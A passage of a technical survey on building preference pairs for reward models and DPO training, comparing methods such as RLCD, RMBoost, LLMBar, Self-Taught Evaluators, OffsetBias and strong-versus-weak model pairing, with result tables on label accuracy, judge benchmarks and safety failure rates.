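Other work suggests that widening the gap in quality between paired answers eventually stops helping. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) studies the common practice of pairing the best and worst of several scored answers. More samples give a wider gap, but beyond a point they didn't improve the model trained with DPO. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) looks for difficult examples directly, by searching for bad answers that a reward model scores highly.

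### Agreement with human preferences

Yang and colleagues tested their preference models on 2,000 pairs labelled by people. The table shows those results alongside the accuracy of the training labels, as estimated by the separate reward model. All figures are percentages, and random guessing would score 50.

| Task and writer | Judge's labels correct | Constructed labels correct | Model trained on judge's labels | Model trained on constructed labels |
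|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 44 | 54 | 35.6 | 52.4 |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 46 | 60 | 45.7 | 55.9 |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 56 | 68 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 66 | 74 | 66.2 | 66.7 |

Labeling by construction beats the judge in every row, but on harmlessness this is mostly because the judge is so poor. A judge that scores below 50% would do better if its labels were reversed. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and choose the more harmful answer. Some of the judge's instructions also asked for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

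When Yang and colleagues added worked examples to the judge's scoring prompt, the resulting 30B preference model reached 57.0% on harmlessness, slightly above RLCD's 55.9%. The 7B version rose only to 40.6%. However, the policy trained with the improved 30B judge gave nearly the same apologetic non-answer to a question about breaking into a shed, a harmless remark about a flight and a request for insults.

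The bottom row is harder to explain because the constructed labels were 8 points more accurate than the judge's, but the preference model gained only half a point, which is within the sampling error. Perhaps the model learned less from the clearer pairs, as the trade-off above suggests. It may also have learned to recognise the positive prompt's style, which would not help on the human-labelled pairs because they weren't written with RLCD's prompts.

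### RLCD-Rescore: the same answers with a judge's labels

RLCD differs from RLAIF in both its answers and its labels. To separate the effects of these two changes, Yang and colleagues built a variant called RLCD-Rescore, which kept RLCD's contrasting answers but had LLaMA relabel every pair using RLAIF's scoring prompts. As in UltraFeedback, the prompt used to generate the answers varies but isn't used in rating them.

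They trained a policy on each version and had GPT-4 compare the policies' outputs. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons won by the policy trained on constructed labels, then the percentage won by the one trained on the judge's labels.

| What GPT-4 compared | 7B writer and judge | 30B writer and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0 – 14.0 | 54.6 – 45.4 |
| Helpfulness, on the harmlessness requests | 75.8 – 24.2 | 53.2 – 46.8 |
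| Helpfulness, on the helpfulness requests | 86.3 – 13.7 | 47.3 – 52.7 |
| Story outlines | 88.8 – 11.2 | 36.4 – 63.6 |

RLCD-Rescore keeps RLCD's contrasting answers but has a judge label them. At 7B, RLCD beat this variant by about as much as it beat ordinary RLAIF, and by more on outlines. The contrasting answers apparently gave no benefit once a weak judge had labelled them. The judge, LLaMA-7B, could follow a short hint about how to behave, but it couldn't reliably tell afterwards which of the two answers was better. Yang and colleagues also noticed that it may have favoured whichever answer came second.

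At 30B the judge had become competitive, and it won clearly on outlines. That win needs some caution because it rests on GPT-4's evaluations alone. In a separate GPT-4 comparison of 30B outlines, ordinary RLAIF beat RLCD by a similar margin, 64.1 to 35.9. But human raters scored RLCD slightly higher on a sample of the same outlines, and GPT-4 agreed with their individual choices only 59% of the time.

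RLCD-Rescore is strong evidence about weak judges, but it doesn't test whether the preference model learned traces of the prompt. RLCD and RLCD-Rescore use the same answers, so both contain the same traces. Relabelling weakens the link between those traces and the label, but it also changes how many labels are correct, and we can't separate the two effects using only the final win rates.

A preference model that had learned only traces of the prompt would not necessarily produce a bad policy. It would push the policy towards text that sounds as if it had been written under "(harmless response)", and GPT-4 would probably prefer such text to the output of a policy trained on nearly random rewards. We would therefore expect the 86.0 to 14.0 result whether the preference model had learned harmlessness or just how text written under the positive prompt sounds.

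A more direct test would use constructed pairs that the preference model hadn't seen. If only 54% of the 7B harmlessness labels are correct, a model that judged harmlessness perfectly would match 54% of them. A model that matched 80% must be using other features that reveal which prompt produced each answer. Another test would use human-labeled pairs in which the positive prompt produced both answers, so that traces of the prompt wouldn't distinguish them.

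### RMBoost: choosing the label before writing the answer

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assigns the label even earlier. A model first writes an ordinary answer. The developer then decides whether the second answer should be better or worse, and the model writes it based on the first. The developer's instructions define several aspects of quality, such as factuality and completeness, and direct the model to pick a few on which to improve or worsen the original.

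Shen and colleagues describe the choice between methods as a trade between wrong labels and unnatural answers. RLAIF's answers are natural but some of its labels are wrong. For RLCD, they assume correct labels and measure the distortion with a weight on each pair:

weight = P(y⁺ | x, good prompt) · P(y⁻ | x, bad prompt) / [ P(y⁺ | x) · P(y⁻ | x) ]

A weight of 1 means the pair is as likely under RLCD as under ordinary sampling. If the good prompt makes a stock phrase ten times as common, answers with that phrase are over-represented and the weight rises. RMBoost samples its first answer normally, so only the second answer contributes to the distortion. On a question-answering dataset, RMBoost's typical weight was closer to 1 than RLCD's.

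The assumption that the labels are correct is doubtful for RMBoost. When Shen and colleagues had a judge check the finished pairs, it disagreed with about 25% of RMBoost's labels and less than 5% of RLCD's. They think RLCD did better because it changes only one aspect at a time, but the RLCD prompts they print for question answering cover three aspects. RLCD's pairs may instead have been easier to tell apart, by quality or by style.

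They compared the methods by training four small reward models on three datasets, with Google's PaLM 2-L writing the answers. In all twelve combinations, a reward model trained only on RLCD's data predicted the test preferences better than one trained only on RLAIF's, by 2 to 11 points. This suggests that labelling answers by the prompt that wrote them can still help with a stronger model than LLaMA-30B. But the two methods also used different answers, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. RMBoost did better than RLCD in seven combinations, worse in four and the same in one, and most of the differences were about a point.

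Filtering out the disputed pairs had little effect. In a test that mixed synthetic and human-labelled data, skipping the filter lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.2 on another, and made no difference on the third. The filter also can't remove a shortcut that comes from the prompt. It keeps a pair only when the judge agrees with the constructed label, so every pair it keeps still has the label set by its prompt.

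Editing an existing answer leaves a new kind of trace. If developers ask for better and worse versions equally often, signs of editing alone won't predict the label, but signs of deliberate damage will. For this reason, *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model for text and images, rejects pairs made by introducing errors. It cites several studies in which reward models learned the patterns that separate edited answers from originals. The model's developers instead sampled several answers to questions with known solutions and had existing models check them.

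### Whether later methods check their labels

Some successors to RLCD still label each answer by the prompt that produced it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PopAlign*, combined RLCD's contrasting prompts with five other ways of producing a better and a worse answer, and trained on the resulting pairs without a labelling step. They audited 200 samples afterwards. GPT-4 agreed with 75.5% of the labels from RLCD-style prompts, but PairRM, a model trained to compare answers, agreed with only 56.5%. Because the two judges differ so much, the true error rate could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly half.

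Their best alternative had the model first write down how to give a good or a bad answer and then follow its own advice. GPT-4 agreed with 91.5% of those labels and PairRM with 85.5%. But because each answer follows a different plan, the two lose some of the similarity that RLCD's second rule was meant to preserve. The audit measures whether the chosen answer is better but provides little information about other differences between the two.

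Bilibili, a Chinese video company, used a one-sided version of RLCD to create pairs that would teach its small Index models to refuse unsafe requests. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to make the model refuse and marked that refusal as chosen over its normal answer. They describe no rating step.

They had also tried refusals written by people, which made the trained model refuse too often and forget other skills. The model would have been unlikely to write those refusals itself. Prompting the model for its own refusals avoided both problems, so in this case a constructed label came with better answers to train on.

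Other developers check the answers but not whether one is better than the other. In *LiteSearch-VL*, Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026) trained small models to answer questions about images by searching the web. They took the chosen steps from existing records of a stronger system. GPT-5 wrote the rejected steps, making a specified mistake such as answering too early or repeating a search.

At first, 54% of the rejected steps in an audited sample had some defect. GPT-5 sometimes revealed that a step was meant to be wrong with phrases like "I might mistakenly", which a model could learn to avoid without learning anything about searching. Khaki and colleagues told GPT-5 to stay in character and to refer only to images that existed, and the defect rate in the sample fell to zero. A program also screened every step for telltale phrases, format errors and leaked answers.

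The program can confirm that a "wrong tool" step uses a different tool, but not that the tool was a bad choice. It also doesn't address the use of different models to write the chosen and rejected steps. Training on about 234,000 of these pairs raised average accuracy by 1.0 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger, with overlapping confidence intervals.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) replaces the assumed label with a grade. A model rewrites an answer to make it fail in a particular way, then grades the new version against every item on a checklist. The instructions allow partial credit and say that the answer needn't fail every item. If the rewrite doesn't fail as intended, the grades will show it, as long as the model grades its own work accurately.

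*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It starts from an answer that failed and has a teacher model write a prompt that the answer does satisfy. It keeps the reversed pair only after checks for truthfulness, safety and leakage, and discards ambiguous cases. People also audited the new prompts. Unlike filtering, reversal makes an answer that was rejected under one prompt the chosen answer under another, so the answer's style alone can't predict its label.

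## Self-Taught Evaluators and LLMBar: answers written for a different instruction

RLCD gets its rejected answers by prompting a model to behave badly. Another way is to ask the model for a good answer to a slightly different question, x'. A good answer to x' is usually a bad answer to the original question, x, so a developer can mark it as rejected and pair it with an ordinary answer to x without anyone reading either one.

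The rejected answer in such a pair may be accurate and well written. Its only fault is that it answers a different request, so a reward model or LLM judge should have to read the request to detect it. The LLMBar benchmark uses these pairs to test judges, and the Self-Taught Evaluators method uses them to train judges. However, if the two answers also differ in other ways, a judge may be able to pick the right one without reading the request.

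### A worked pair

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar from 419 pairs of answers. They explain how they made this one:

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Request x | Calculate the surface area of a cube with a side of 4 |
| Altered request x' | How do you calculate the surface area of a cube? |
| Chosen answer, written for x | 96 |
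| Rejected answer, written for x' | Two sentences of explanation that end with the formula 6s² |

The user asked for a number, so a rater that checks the answers against the request picks "96", while one that rewards polish picks the explanation because it has full sentences and a formula. If the user had asked x' instead, the explanation would be the better answer and "96" would be useless.

The chosen answer to x, from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, was originally 144, which is wrong. The constructed label therefore ranked it above a formula that would have led the user to the right number, until Zeng and colleagues corrected the answer by hand.

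### How Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar

LLMBar has a Natural set and four adversarial sets, which are meant to mislead the judge.

| Set | Pairs | Source of the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference datasets |
| Neighbor | 134 | The dataset's own answer to a similar request |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a variation that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to write an answer to x that looks right but doesn't help |
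| Manual | 46 | The researchers themselves |

For the Natural set, they kept or edited pairs so that one answer was objectively better. For Neighbor, they searched the dataset that x came from for the most similar request that still fell below a similarity cutoff, ε:

x' = the request z with the highest sim(x, z), subject to sim(x, z) < ε

Here sim is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two requests. The tuned LLaMA-7B answered x, while the answer to x' came from ChatGPT, the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 or a person. The wrong answer, the one written for x', therefore usually came from the better writer. In UltraFeedback, answers in the style of the GPT models tend to get high scores, but in Neighbor a judge that favours that style should do worse than chance.

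Zeng and colleagues then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on every adversarial candidate pair, with the answers in both orders. They discarded a pair if most of the eight verdicts matched the intended label, so that only difficult pairs remained. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and removed or repaired those in which the answer to x' also suited x. In a sample of 80 finished pairs, two team members who hadn't curated the data agreed 94% of the time.

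The table gives accuracy in percent, measured in 2023. Guessing would score 50. The reward model comes from AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit, and was trained on human labels.

| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 |
| ChatGPT, improved prompt | 82.5 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 38.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
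| GPT-4, improved prompt | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 |

On LLMBar's Neighbor set, ChatGPT with the plain prompt chose the wrong answer more than 80% of the time, partly because the filter kept pairs that ChatGPT had misjudged. But the AlpacaFarm reward model, which the filter didn't use, also scored far below chance on three of the adversarial sets.

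The improved prompt gave the judge rules, mainly to prioritize following the instruction over qualities such as level of detail. It also had the judge write up to three questions for checking whether an answer to the particular request was good, and write its own answer for reference. GPT-4 gained 21 points on Neighbor and 13 on GPTInst, both subsets where the rejected answer responds to a different request. It lost 4 points on GPTOut, or about two pairs.

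The rules alone produced much of this gain, raising GPT-4's accuracy on Neighbor to 78.7%. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the mismatches once the prompt specified what to look for. When the prompt also included an instruction to reason before giving a verdict, accuracy on Neighbor fell to 75.0%, and Zeng and colleagues observed that the reasoning often favoured the more polished answer.

### Training a judge on altered instructions

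Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used altered instructions to train a judge without any human preference labels. Each round of training goes through these steps:

1. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, answers a request x in the usual way. This is the chosen answer.
2. Mixtral then receives x and its first answer, writes a related but different request x', and answers that as well as it can. This is the rejected answer.
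3. The current judge reads x and the two answers in random order and writes 15 assessments, each with some reasoning and a verdict.
4. A filter removes every assessment whose verdict contradicts the constructed label and keeps one of the rest at random. If none are left, the pair drops out.
5. The team fine-tunes Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the assessments that remain, and the result becomes the judge for the next round.

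The requests were 20,582 reasoning questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Mixtral was the judge in the first round. Every round started from the original Llama model, so only the training text carried over. Wang and colleagues expected more pairs to survive the filter as the judge improved, which would gradually add harder examples.

The rejected answer is conditioned on x', on Mixtral's first answer, and on a request for something that would not be a good response to x, so the prompt partly resembles RLCD's negative prompt. A judge trained with altered instructions scored 83.8 on RewardBench, a test of reward models and judges, compared with 80.7 for one trained on answers generated by asking directly for a bad answer.

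Five rounds of training raised the RewardBench score from 75.4 to 88.3. In 2024 that was higher than GPT-4's 84.3 and close to the scores of the best reward models trained on human labels. The last row shows the result of the same procedure with human ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct at the start | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
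| After round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| After round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| After round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human ratings, after round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

Chat Hard improved the most, by 25 points, and accounts for about half of the overall gain. But 419 of its 456 pairs come from LLMBar, and many of those have a rejected answer written for an altered request, as in the training data. Between rounds 3 and 5, Chat Hard rose by another 5 points while Reasoning fell by 3, so the later rounds may have specialised the judge in this kind of pair.

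The gains were smaller on ordinary answers that people had compared. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2 and from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench. Still, the judge learned something broader than how to recognize pairs like those it trained on. Its Safety score rose by 22 points even though the team had selected only reasoning questions for training.

Developers now use trained judges to reward models during training as well as to test them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how judges and reward models extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing, and warns that the scores remain proxies for the real objective. A judge that overlooks the difference between x and x' rewards the model in training for answering the wrong question.

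### OffsetBias: GPT-4 writes the wrong answer

In Self-Taught Evaluators, Mixtral writes both answers, so both share its general style. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) instead had the stronger model write the rejected answer, as in Neighbor. GPT-4 wrote x' and answered it, while the answer to x came from the weaker GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset. They wanted to counteract ordinary preference data, in which GPT-4's answers are usually preferred.

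The dataset contains 3,062 of these off-topic pairs and 5,442 pairs in which a model inserted a deliberate error. Park and colleagues added them to 268,000 ordinary preference examples and trained a judge from Llama-3-8B. Compared with training on the ordinary examples alone, this raised accuracy from 64.2% to 81.0% on Neighbor and from 73.4% to 91.8% on GPTInst.

The off-topic pairs helped mainly on LLMBar. Without them, the judge's accuracy there fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, but it changed by less than half a point on each of two other benchmarks. Park and colleagues attribute the LLMBar result to the similarity between their method and GPTInst.

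The judge may also have simply learned to reject GPT-4's style, since GPT-4 wrote all the rejected answers in the off-topic pairs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that counter-examples introduce a bias in the opposite direction, and they recommend using the dataset only alongside others.

Two of their results suggest that the judge relied little on this shortcut. GPT-4 also wrote the rejected answers in GPTOut, so a judge that rejected GPT-4's style should have improved there, but accuracy rose by only one point. Such a judge should also have got worse on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 is one of six competing models, but the trained judge's agreement with people rose from 73.7% to 77.9%. The 268,000 ordinary examples probably helped by rewarding the style that the new pairs penalised.

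### When the answer to x' also answers x

The constructed label is correct only if the answer to x' fails as an answer to x. Zeng and colleagues list some of GPT-4's altered requests. In one pair, one request is to explain why we feel remorse when we see our actions as immoral, and the other is to explain why we feel guilt when we think our behaviour is unethical. Almost any answer to one would also answer the other.

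Wang and colleagues include a training example with the same problem. The user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers are 35%, with the same calculation. The judge gives both full marks for accuracy and relevance, then picks one for using the term "percentage difference". The filter keeps only verdicts that match the label, so this one must have matched, and the judge was then trained to reproduce an invented reason for an arbitrary choice.

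The filter can't catch many such cases. If p is the chance that a single verdict matches the label, and the 15 verdicts are independent, then

P(pair survives) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

If a judge disagrees with the label nine times out of ten (p = 0.1), the pair is still kept 79% of the time. When both answers are equally good and p is about 0.5, the pair is almost always kept. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of their labels are wrong.

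Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether x and x' mean the same thing. This check would probably remove the question about guilt. But two different requests can share a good answer, as the percentage example suggests, so a better check would test whether the answer to x' satisfies x.

They then discarded pairs that two existing judges both labelled correctly, because these were too easy. This may make the problem worse. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of labels are wrong and that one judge identifies the better answer 80% of the time. Dropping every pair on which the judge agrees with the label would keep 20% of the correctly labelled pairs and 80% of the mislabelled ones, raising the share of wrong labels from 5% to 17%. LLMBar's filter has the same tendency, which is why the check by hand mattered so much.

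These errors also depend on which model writes each answer. When one model writes both answers and both satisfy x, the label is close to random. When GPT-4 writes the rejected answer, that answer is probably the better one, so the label is more likely to be reversed.

### How much reward models use the request

Altered-instruction pairs should teach a model to check answers against the request. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models for mathematics already do this by removing or swapping the question. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks.

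| Reward model and number of solutions | No selection | Correct question | No question | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, 16 solutions | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, 16 solutions | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, 8 solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume. The second and third columns support this for the Skywork models. The evidence is weaker for the Llama model, which lost about three of its ten points of improvement when the question was missing.

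The last column shows that the models use the question when it is given. If they didn't, replacing it with a different question would do no more harm than removing it, but for the Llama model the replacement eliminated the entire benefit of selection. The reward models may do well without the question because a written solution usually repeats the important numbers. All the candidates also answer the same problem, so the models never have to reject a good solution to a different one.

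A fairer test would use each answer under both requests. Under x the answer "96" should win, and under x' the formula should. A model that ignores the request gives the two answers the same difference in score, d, both times, so its total loss on the two pairs is

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

This loss is smallest when d = 0, where it equals 1.39, the loss from guessing. As with the reversed pairs in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, style alone can't predict the label. Self-Taught Evaluators and OffsetBias both produce a different instruction x' and an answer to it, but train only on comparisons under the original instruction x.

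Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a benchmark with this property. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then a prompt to suit each one. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop. Each answer is right under its own prompt and wrong under the other three, so a rating model that ignores the prompt gets exactly half the pairs right and picks the best of the four answers a quarter of the time.

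| Scorer | Pairs correct (%) | Best of four correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any model that ignores the prompt | 50 | 25 |
| Tülu 3 8B, trained with DPO | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B, ranking all four answers | 69.8 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 |

The Skywork and Qwen models scored highest of the 24 set-ups that Zhou and Li tested. A model could reach 70% by following the prompt for 40% of the answer pairs and ignoring it for the rest. Qwen's rankings were also unstable. When Zhou and Li reworded a prompt twice without changing its meaning, Qwen ranked the four answers in the same order all three times in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for Skywork.

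All four answers in the benchmark address the same task and differ in traits such as formality and length. Missing a preference for formal language is less serious than accepting an answer to another question, so these models might do much better on pairs like LLMBar's. People also checked only a fifth of the material, so some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark.

The Bradley–Terry loss only compares answers to the same request, so it doesn't constrain how the scores for x compare with the scores for x'. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained two versions of a small reward model that differed only in whether the loss also included the average human rating of the answers to each request. The version without the averages was slightly better at ranking answers to a single request (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%). But when each version was used to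 select the top 30% of answers across many requests, the answers selected by the version without the averages were rated 0.12 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 4.

Reward models can also respond to parts of the request that should make no difference. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) took the Skywork model that ranked first in Zhou and Li's benchmark and had it score identical answers under two prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The model gave systematically higher rewards when the prompt described someone as white or male. It also gave each answer a small bonus, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, under the prompt that had produced it. The model apparently detected a slight fit between an answer and its original prompt, even though the answer contained no demographic wording.

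Other researchers try to teach models during training how answers correspond to requests. *GRAM* (2025) takes the view that ordinary language-model training doesn't teach this, so it first trains a model to write two answers to each request, then trains it to choose between answers.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) trains a separate network to reconstruct the meaning of the request from the answer, and uses the network's error as an extra signal for the reward model. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. A good answer to x' should lead the network to reconstruct x' instead of x, which would expose the mismatch. But the cube example would be a hard case, because "96" reveals almost nothing about the request, while the rejected explanation mentions both the cube and its surface area.

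## Stronger model against weaker model: when the author decides the label

Ordinary preference data usually favours the stronger model's answer. Some developers make this a rule by collecting one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, and always marking the strong model's as chosen. This is labelling by construction, as in RLCD, but the label depends on which model wrote the answer rather than on which prompt was used.

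### Intel's Orca pairs

A widely used example is a set of 12,859 pairs from Intel. The chosen answers came from OpenAI models and the rejected ones from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The model card for Intel's *Neural-Chat-v3-1*, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, lists these pairs as the model's DPO data.

Argilla's *Clean a Preference Dataset with JudgeLMTask and GPT4-turbo* describes an audit of the labels. Staff shuffled the two answers in each pair and had GPT-4 Turbo rate both. Its ratings matched the label on about 7,000 pairs, contradicted it on about 2,000 and tied on about 4,000, though the code also counts a pair as a tie if the judge returned no rating. Excluding ties, the ratings agreed with the rule about 78% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo comes from the same company as the models that wrote the chosen answers, so if it favours their style, the rule is less accurate than the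 78% suggests.

The company then dropped the ties and every pair whose better answer scored below 8, and swapped the labels that the judge had reversed, which left 5,922 pairs. Argilla's *distilabeled OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B* reports that training a model on these pairs with DPO raised its average score on four benchmark suites from 52.4 to 54.0. The same recipe with Intel's original pairs reached 53.5, so training on the unchecked labels gave about two-thirds of the gain. The filter changed both the labels and the selection of answers, so we can't tell which change produced the rest.

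### Seven ways of building pairs

The rule looks much worse in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built preference pairs in seven ways from the same 10,000 prompts and trained the models on each set with DPO. They did this once with general prompts from UltraFeedback and once with prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

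With the general prompts, the choice of method changed a model's average over five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by two points at most. Individual test scores varied more. When GPT-4o's answers were always chosen over the model's own, all six models scored 4 to 11 points higher on TruthfulQA than when a reward model ranked their own answers. One Mistral model also scored six points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These tests are mostly multiple choice, so they may not show changes in how a model writes. AlpacaEval, where Huang and Goyal found large differences between kinds of pairs, compares written answers.

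To test safety, the team sent each trained model 100 harmful requests from a public test set. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a failure. The averages below cover all six models.

| Chosen answer over rejected answer | Label decided by | Average failure rate (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's human-preferred answer over the model's own | Source | 56.5 | 31–69 |
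| Larger model's answer over the model's own | Source | 54.8 | 33–69 |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | Source | 53.8 | 30–66 |
| Best over worst from six models of similar size | Reward model | 28.3 | 3–45 |
| Dataset's original pairs | People | 25.7 | 4–41 |
| Best over worst from all eleven models | Reward model | 22.2 | 4–39 |
| Best over worst of the model's own answers | Reward model | 14.3 | 1–29 |

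Training on a model's own ranked answers gave the lowest failure rate for all six models, and the same pattern held for harmful prompts from another dataset. The three direct pairings, in which the source alone decides the label, did about equally badly. The strength of the model that wrote the chosen answers seems to matter little here. The human-preferred answers in the top row came from Alpaca models, which are far weaker than GPT-4o, but training on them worked no better or worse than training on GPT-4o's answers.

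The pool of eleven models had a lower average failure rate than the pool of six, although the title suggests that using more models causes the trouble. By a cruder measure, which looks for stock refusal phrases, models trained on the large pool's answers failed 36% of the time, against 54% for models trained on their own answers. Perhaps the models trained on the pool's answers learned standard wording for refusals, while the others refused in their own words.

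The results also have no row for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether direct pairing made them less safe or only failed to make them safer.

### Signs of a shortcut

Wang and colleagues think that direct pairing lets a model learn surface signs of which model wrote an answer instead of learning safety. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were always chosen, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high when a reward model ranked the model's own answers. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers had therefore learned to tell nearly every pair apart, yet it failed more than half of the safety test on average.

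Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to label single answers as chosen or rejected. The classifier adds up weighted features of a text and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. On the GPT-4o pairs, chosen answers scored close to 1 and rejected ones close to 0, with almost no overlap. On the model's own answers, the two groups overlapped. Across all the models and kinds of pairs, the safest results came at moderate levels of separability. The researchers suggest that a model learns style from answers that are too easy to separate, and learns nothing from answers that are too hard to separate because they differ too little in safety.

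This evidence is consistent with a shortcut but doesn't prove one. If every chosen answer refused a harmful request and every rejected answer complied, a linear classifier could separate them by the refusals, which is the difference training should teach. A fast drop in the loss is ambiguous for the same reason.

An earlier experiment shows that training curves can be a poor guide to results. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, built two datasets in which GPT-4 Turbo's answer was always chosen over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own. In one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote its answer from scratch. In the other, it made minimal revisions to Llama's answer. The training curves looked very similar, but scores differed on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The best checkpoint trained with DPO lost 5.0 points with the fresh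 answers and gained 0.6 with the revisions. On a later version of the test, the changes were −3.1 and +5.1.

The author decided the label in both datasets, so that rule can't explain the difference. The revisions shared more wording with the rejected answers than the fresh answers did, with an average token overlap of 43% against 24%. The fresh answers weren't bad, since Llama gained 2.5 points when it imitated them without any rejected answers. The harm came from the contrast between the fresh and rejected answers, which included many differences unrelated to quality.

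Wang and colleagues tried to find out which differences caused the failures in their own data. They used the pairs from the top row of the table, on which the model they tested had a failure rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched the average length of chosen and rejected answers, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 requests, changes of two points could easily be chance. Removing stray formatting, such as role labels and list markers, raised the rate to 60%. These results make it unlikely that length, formatting or relevance alone explains the failures, but each test removed one difference and left the others in place. The team doesn't report whether the classifier could still separate the answers afterwards.

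### Separating the author from the labeller

Direct pairing differs from ranking a model's own answers in both who wrote the answers and how they were labelled. The pooled conditions help separate these effects because several models still wrote the answers, but a reward model chose the best and worst. Their failure rates of 28.3% and 22.2% are much closer to the 14.3% for a model's own answers than to the 54% to 57% for direct pairing. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from labelling answers by their source, and a smaller part from mixing authors. This split is rough because the pools also offered more answers to choose from. A reward model may also score some authors' answers higher, in which case authorship would still partly predict the label.

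In the table, the dataset's original pairs and the pairs in the top row have the same chosen answers and differ only in the rejected ones. Replacing the dataset's rejected answers with the trained model's raised the failure rate from 25.7% to 56.5%, so the chosen answers can't be responsible for the increase.

One explanation for the result is that the models had already received some safety training, so some of their own answers were probably decent refusals. Direct pairing marks those refusals as rejected without anyone reading them, which trains the model to refuse less. A reward model could have caught many of these mistakes. This explanation is simpler than a shortcut, which would also account for the result because the two answers now come from recognisably different sources.

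Wang and colleagues describe a variant that would test this, in which a reward model picks the winner between GPT-4o's answer and the model's own. Their results tables don't include it.

### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues use the same labelling rule and reach a far more favourable conclusion. Their "delta learning hypothesis" is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it would write.

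Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a small experiment on formatting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about 5.9 bold section headings per answer. When they fine-tuned it to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. When they trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, it wrote 1.1. The model had learned to favor more headings, and it went far beyond the three in the preferred examples. Such extrapolation is encouraging if the preferred answers differ in quality, but here they differed only in style, so the result also shows the model learning a shortcut.

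Their comparison with Tülu 3 started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an intermediate version of that model, and used about 265,000 pairs each time. They also tried two other pairs of small models. The table gives the average score on 11 benchmarks and the average on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreak scores come from a separate appendix. Higher is better in both columns.

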